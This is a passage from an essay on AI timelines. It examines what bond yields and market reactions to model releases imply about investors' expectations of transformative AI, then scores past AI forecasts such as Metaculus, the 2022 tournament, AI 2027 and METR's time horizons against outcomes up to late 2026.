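We can't account for investors' uncertainty by just averaging 3% and 31%, because a bond is worth most to its owner in futures where the owner is alive and not rich. The version of Cotra's 2022 timelines that Chow and colleagues used implies about a 63% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. If such AI were certain to kill everyone, a 30-year bond would be useful in only 37% of futures, so investors would pay only 37% as much for it. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds about 3.5 percentage points to the bond's yield, the annual return from holding it to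 the end. If AI made everyone rich instead, the bond would be worth very little in those futures, and the yield would rise by a similar amount. In the model, the 30-year real rate is 2.8% without transformative AI, 5.8% if any such AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to be fatal.

The date matters much more than the danger:

| Investors' belief at the end of 2022 | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
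| --- | --- |
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 timelines) | about 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below even the model's figure for a world without transformative AI. Simple models of this kind are known to overestimate rates, so Chow and colleagues relied on the differences between scenarios. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years and not particularly likely within 30 to 50.

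This conclusion applies to explosive growth, not to AGI in general. Metaculus forecasters expected 7.4% growth after AGI, and at that growth rate the Ramsey rule with σ of 1 gives a real interest rate of only 8.4%.

### Whether interest rates follow growth and survival

Many economists have looked for a link between real interest rates and growth and found a weak or even negative one. Chow and colleagues blame the difficulty of measuring expected inflation, which economists have to subtract from ordinary bond yields to get real rates. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and found that higher real rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points.

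*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version, added professional forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries and reached similar results. If the pattern in the bond data is taken literally, the 10-year US real rate at the end of 2022 implied future growth of 2.6% a year. But none of the four economies ever grew at close to 30%, so applying the pattern to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

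Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction, so they relied on how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but neither concerns interest rates. Fear of a lesser disaster may instead lower rates, because people who expect to survive it save to prepare.

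### How bonds respond to new AI models

Another way to test the theory is to see how yields respond to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if a release made investors expect transformative AI sooner. Instead they fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall started before the release dates, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

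Other news also moves bond yields. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. To test whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the many bonds tested, they found a change at least as large about 4% of the time within 15 trading days on either side of the dates, and 13% of the time within 30. A second test, which didn't assume that companies choose release dates independently, gave 8% and 15%. This is moderate evidence that the releases affected yields.

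They also sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier or later around the same time. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the median moved earlier, and for those the chance figures in the first test were 0.7% and 4%. Unlike the overall fall in yields, this result depends on Metaculus, so it can't count as a fully separate check on the platform.

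In a simple version of the theory, each release would have lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in forecast growth would total about 1.5 points, most of a rich economy's normal growth. It's hard to believe that investors lowered their forecasts that much because of good news about AI, and Andrews and Farboodi thought it natural to look for other explanations.

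One reason AI could lower interest rates is that its gains would be very unequal. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by economist Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people who buy safe bonds may have less to spend even as the economy grows. A related model by Ricardo Caballero starts from the fact that rich people save a larger share of what they have. If AI makes them richer, their extra savings push rates down.

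Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that wealthy people's decisions influence interest rates the most, and that 30% growth would be impossible unless the benefits spread through the whole economy. The second argument is weaker against Maresca, whose model has growth of 11%.

Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron suggested in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect in the price of insurance against a US default and found no strong pattern. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared closed models, which companies keep to themselves, with open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones, a difference that none of these theories obviously explains.

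The form of growth could matter too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brought products that don't exist yet, such as a treatment that slowed ageing, people might save more now to afford them.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same fall in yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in the study's title with a plain "No". In the study's 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. The later interpretation seems better to me, but it weakens the original argument from low rates, because if good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield doesn't show that investors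 expect AI to arrive late.

### Yields and spending in late 2026

Real yields have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote their essay. The 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 24 September 2026 it was about 2.95%, according to Kotok (2026) in *The Scott Bessent Trade*. Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, gave the same figure for 10-year bonds in early December. Chinn (2026) showed in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September came from real yields rather than expected inflation.

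If growing expectations of AI had caused the whole rise in yields of about 1.35 points since 2022, the table above would imply that investors now see just over a 20% chance of transformative AI within about 20 years. But the late-2026 yield is also almost exactly what the model gives for a world without transformative AI. The estimate depends on whether we use the change in yields or their level, and there is no obvious way to choose.

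Investors' timelines are much longer than the shortest ones in the funded field. Karnofsky now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. If investors agreed with him, and growth then rose to 30%, the 30-year real interest rate in the model would be around 15%.

AI may have raised bond yields through borrowing rather than expectations of future wealth. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Buyers wanted higher returns to take on these bonds. But governments were also borrowing heavily, with a US deficit of about $1.9 trillion, and investors also attributed the higher yields to strong growth, central banks' expected rate rises and the end of their bond purchases.

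Finance experts mostly emphasise government debt. In a poll covered by Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026), about 80% agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise in yields, though many added that there were other causes. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, compared saving and investment across the US economy and blamed the budget deficit. Companies were borrowing far less, relative to their saving, than in the technology bubble of the early 2000s.

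Two falls in AI share prices give weak, conflicting evidence on whether AI was holding up long-term yields, since each covers only a week. When AI shares fell in early November, long-term yields hardly moved, and Brooks took this as evidence in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that AI had not been holding them up. But when AI shares fell in October, the 10-year yield dropped from above 5.3% to 5.1% within a week. Investors may have expected AI companies to borrow less, or they may simply have moved money from shares into something safer.

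Company spending suggests more optimism than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers from technology companies' heavy investment and from industry forecasts that the companies expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. This method measures what the leaders of AI companies believe. They have put a great deal of money behind that belief, but they also need investors to share it.

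### Who sets the prices

Few investors buy 30-year bonds because of their views about the 2050s. In September 2026 the US Treasury offered to buy back up to $6 billion of long-term bonds and found too few sellers. Kotok guessed that the owners were holding the bonds to match payments due decades later, as pension funds and insurers do. Such owners have little reason to sell because of an AGI forecast. The Treasury also buys bonds to influence long-term yields, so bond prices partly reflect government policy.

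Chow and colleagues reply that a trader who expects transformative AI in the 2030s doesn't have to wait 30 years to profit. The trader can bet against long-term bonds now and take the profit as soon as other investors come to share that view. They estimated that if yields were three percentage points too low, people who noticed could make at least $1 trillion in total. They thought it unlikely that professional investors would pass up so much money.

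They also gave examples of investors working out secrets. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461%, and the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium. But some people already knew that, and their knowledge could have leaked into the price. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so there is no similar secret for traders to discover.

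A trader who bets on extinction never gets paid if AI kills everyone before other investors change their minds. Borrowing avoids this problem. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being gone in a year, and borrows $10 for a year without interest, expects to repay only $5 on average. But banks limit how much people can borrow against a prediction like that, so fears of extinction probably affect interest rates less than they do in the model.

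Share prices are even harder to interpret. Safe and powerful AI would raise many companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices further. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around model releases.

High share prices may also reflect useful products that fall well short of transforming the economy. Under the EA Forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, one commenter thought investors must see a real chance of AGI to value technology companies so highly. Another replied that AI could justify the prices by making office workers much more productive. The post's author had looked through analysts' reports and found that even the optimists expected a fairly ordinary extension of computers and the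 internet. This discussion took place in December 2025, when AI could do much less, but the distinction still applies. The record share prices of August 2026 show that investors expected large profits, but not whether they expected economic growth of 30% a year.

Investors are also less independent of AI companies than they are of AI safety funders. Much of what they know about AI comes from the companies' announcements and financial reports, and the companies' borrowing may have helped raise yields. If a funder cited AI company employees' expectations, as Coefficient Giving's AI teams have, and then cited the companies' spending or share prices as confirmation, it would partly count the same people's optimism twice, even though no AI safety money had changed hands.

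### What profitable bets show

Some people in the field have acted on their timelines. Chow and colleagues noted that Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. They suggested that others could do the same by selling borrowed shares in a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds. The fund's price would fall by roughly 20% for each percentage point that yields rose.

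Anyone who did this at the end of 2022 would have gained roughly 27% by late September 2026, before interest and fees, because a rise of about 1.35 points in yields would have cut the fund's price by that much. But timing mattered a lot. According to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the ordinary 30-year yield rose from 4.63% in late February 2026 to 5.66% on 5 October, then fell to about 5.30% by 23 November. Someone who started betting against the bonds in early October would have been losing money seven weeks later.

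The profit is weak evidence for short timelines, because if most of the finance experts are right, government deficits caused much of the rise in yields. A person can correctly predict that yields will rise and be wrong about why. Profits on AI shares are also hard to interpret, since the shares could have risen because AI was profitable or because other investors became more enthusiastic. We are also more likely to hear about the winners than about people who made the same bet at the wrong time.

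One successful bet also doesn't show that investors are bad judges of AI. Even if bond prices accurately reflect all the available information, they are only a best guess, and somebody will profit whenever that guess is wrong. It would be stronger evidence if people who had published short timelines, and had said in advance how they would invest, kept beating other investors over many separate bets.

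Christiano stood to lose money if his forecast was wrong, so his bet is better evidence that he believed it than anything he could have written in a grant application. An applicant loses nothing by repeating a funder's date, and may even gain by it.

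## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Events are the only check on timelines that nobody in the suspected feedback loop controls. For example, neither funders nor grantees decide how well an AI system does at the International Mathematical Olympiad or how much a company spends on training one. Most of the dates people have given for transformative AI are still in the future, so for now we can score only smaller, shorter-term forecasts about test results, costs and company revenue.

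### Forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had clear answers. Prieto found that the forecasts had no overall bias towards fast or slow progress because two opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

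The error on benchmarks probably matters more. Some of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in any six months may depend on conference deadlines. Prieto doubted that these were good measures of AI progress.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. On Metaculus's log score, higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over all possible answers gets zero. The commissioned forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions of that type. The separate series from late 2019, whose forecasters included AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 and showed no bias towards predicting fast progress. That is mild evidence that people in the field weren't exaggerating, at least about the next three years or so.

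Open Philanthropy also paid for forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt ordered from the company Hypermind in 2021. Steinhardt, then a professor at Berkeley, had been one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016. One question was about MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model at the time could solve 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. A model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters also underestimated progress on the knowledge test MMLU, but overestimated how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberate tampering.

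The prizes were only about $20 per person per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety a high hourly rate to forecast MATH for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had thought Hypermind's 2025 figure surprisingly high when he first saw it.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) covers the second round, when the top MATH score reached 69.6%. This time the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt both came close, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted too low a score on MMLU. At least one participant in the 2022 persuasion tournament had read the first year's results and took them as a warning against underestimating progress. Steinhardt and that participant had evidence in common, but it was a measured result, which is much better to share than a predicted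 date.

### Olympiad gold and the cost of training

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. People often say that the tournament's superforecasters had given this a 1% chance. The correct figure is 2.3%. The 1% was their probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that both groups gave to what happened on four AI questions:

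| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now trust the experts more. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this double counts evidence, because all four results depended on the same improvements in language models. The correct odds may be little higher than the largest single ratio, 3.7.

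The experts' advantage was also limited to AI. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts on climate and on AI were mostly different people, but perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own subject. If so, AI experts would appear to be good forecasters during an AI boom, regardless of their reasoning.

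Yudkowsky's forecast was better than either group's. He gave at least a 16% chance of gold by the end of 2025 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an exchange with Paul Christiano from before the tournament. This partly supports his complaint that others expected too little, though he also thought gold unlikely. Christiano gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any Olympiad up to 2025. The systems that reached gold in 2025 all failed on the sixth problem, usually the hardest. A year later, several systems got perfect scores, according to Cotra's post *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

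Some forecasts of training costs were too high and others too low. Cotra's biological anchors report put the cost of the largest training run in 2025 at $1 billion, while the median superforecaster expected $35 million in 2024. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million for the first year in its series, about five times the superforecasters' figure and less than a fifth of Cotra's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cotra's forecast was for a year later than the superforecasters' and she expected the most expensive run to be one that its developer had not released. But she lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025 when she revised her timelines in 2022.

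Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains why the two sides' numbers differed so much. Many tournament forecasters started from what training cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a company would pay for a model that could transform the economy. The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low by 2023, and some of the tournament's lower forecasts put the cost of the largest training run in 2050 at no more than $200 million.

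This mistake matters because growth in spending again affected the date most of the inputs Hadshar compared. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050. Cotra made errors of her own that pushed her date later. She underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, while Epoch AI later estimated about every nine months. One defender of her report, replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that its timelines were too long, mainly because it left out AI's help with AI research along the way.

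### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario detailed enough to check against events. In it, AI companies fully automate coding and then build superintelligence, both during 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, after a preliminary look at newer data. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. If the 65% pace continued, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and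 mid-2029.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the grade depends on their choice of method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises it from 65% to 75%. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. They disclosed all this, and anyone can regrade the predictions from their spreadsheet.

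The forecasters' timelines have moved both later and earlier. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028, and their August update changed it only slightly.

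In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027, based largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They had found in February that they were overestimating how much AI would help with AI research, but by November they found that they had underestimated it.

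Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. According to METR, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence they had seen. Readers who use the estimate have to trust METR, much as Karnofsky's readers in 2016 had to trust his advisers.

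The same estimate soon spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR's findings four days after they appeared and wrote that they had moved many people towards shorter timelines. He also reported that the doubling showed up on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Counting Epoch's index, METR's report, Mowshowitz's summary and the new forecast from Lifland and colleagues as four separate sources would be double counting.

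### How measurements differ from opinions

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR calculates it from the results of people and models attempting the same software tasks.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 15 and 40 hours. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. In February a newer model reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. By then she worked at METR, so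 she had expected too little despite having access to the measurements and the people making them.

Outsiders can test measurements, unlike opinions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. If the task times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that would shift a forecast date by about five months, which is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and the effect of this possible bias remains untested.

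Forecasting a date from time horizons requires deciding how long a horizon is long enough. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Two people can therefore accept all of METR's published numbers and still disagree by years about when an automated coder will arrive.

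The original tasks have also become too easy for the newest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's update in November, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that models designed new AI evaluations but METR's staff found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate progress on the rest of a researcher's job.

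Progress has been faster still in mathematics, where answers can be checked. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Some of the funding for these measurements comes from people they might influence. Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which may also support work at METR, and OpenAI's model now holds the top score on a test that Epoch built for OpenAI. METR relies on AI companies for access, which gave Anthropic its power to redact. A funder or a company could affect which tasks go into a test, but it is much harder to see how either could produce a rise from 5% to 97.6% on problems that earlier models failed to solve.

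### What an accurate forecast shows

People who expected fast progress on benchmarks have mostly been right. But none of these results tests forecasts of transformative AI in Cotra's sense, which are about economic growth.

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 shows how much the two questions differ. Most of the survey's 421 participants had short timelines, and Epoch AI helped analyse their forecasts.

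| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench score (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but chance could explain the difference. Some people with long timelines, such as Ege Erdil, still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they doubt that the scores are a good guide to the economy. Revenue is harder for them to dismiss, since customers were paying for something useful. Even people with short timelines underestimated revenue by half, although $30 billion is a tiny part of the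 world economy.

Cotra found the same unevenness when she scored her forecasts in August 2026. She thought AI was passing her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted in January. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while video and logistics were only roughly on track. AI had a perfect Olympiad score, but nobody had seen an AI system organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She pointed out that she had chosen milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

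Accurate forecasts also don't prove that the forecasters thought independently. The dozen or so people who repeated Demis Hassabis's prediction in 2018 all turned out to be right, but they count as only one source.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, since people who copy one another make the same errors, but they don't prove it. Hypermind's forecasters, Samotsvety and Steinhardt were all surprised by the MATH result in 2022, and there is no sign that they took their numbers from one another. They had all seen models solve under 7% of the problems, and a low score is a natural starting point for a forecast.

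### Whether the errors follow the money

If funding made people exaggerate urgency, we would expect those closest to Open Philanthropy to have predicted too much progress.

| Forecaster | Tie to the foundation | Expected too little | Expected too much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Commissioned by it | Benchmarks | Computing power, research papers |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Paid by it | MATH, MMLU | Resistance to tampering |
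| Superforecasters, 2022 | It later funded the organiser | Benchmarks, Olympiad gold, training costs | Green technology |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | It later funded the organiser | The same AI benchmarks and Olympiad gold, but by less | Green technology, by more |
| Cotra, 2020 | Employee | Cheaper computing, better algorithms | Probably training budgets |
| AI Digest participants, 2025 | Cotra took part | Revenue, hacking tasks | SWE-bench, public concern |
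| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Kokotajlo had built on Cotra's model | Revenue, slightly | Overall pace in 2025 |
| Cotra, 2026 | Former employee | Software tasks, mathematics | Nothing clear so far |

Almost everyone underestimated what AI would be able to do, including the forecasters the foundation paid and the one it employed. The clearest exception is *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. These errors don't fit the suspected loop, which would predict that funded forecasters expect too much progress. Yudkowsky might answer that funding went with expecting too little, since the foundation's published median was late and the forecasters it paid were too slow. But Steinhardt, who commissioned one set of those forecasts, had expected even less progress than the forecasters did, and he suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have expected less still.

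This is a weak test because nearly every scored forecast has some tie to the foundation, which leaves no proper comparison group. The choice of questions may also matter, since people who worry about AI write most of them and tend to ask about abilities they expect to improve soon. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and covers labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services. These are better indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy than any mathematics test.
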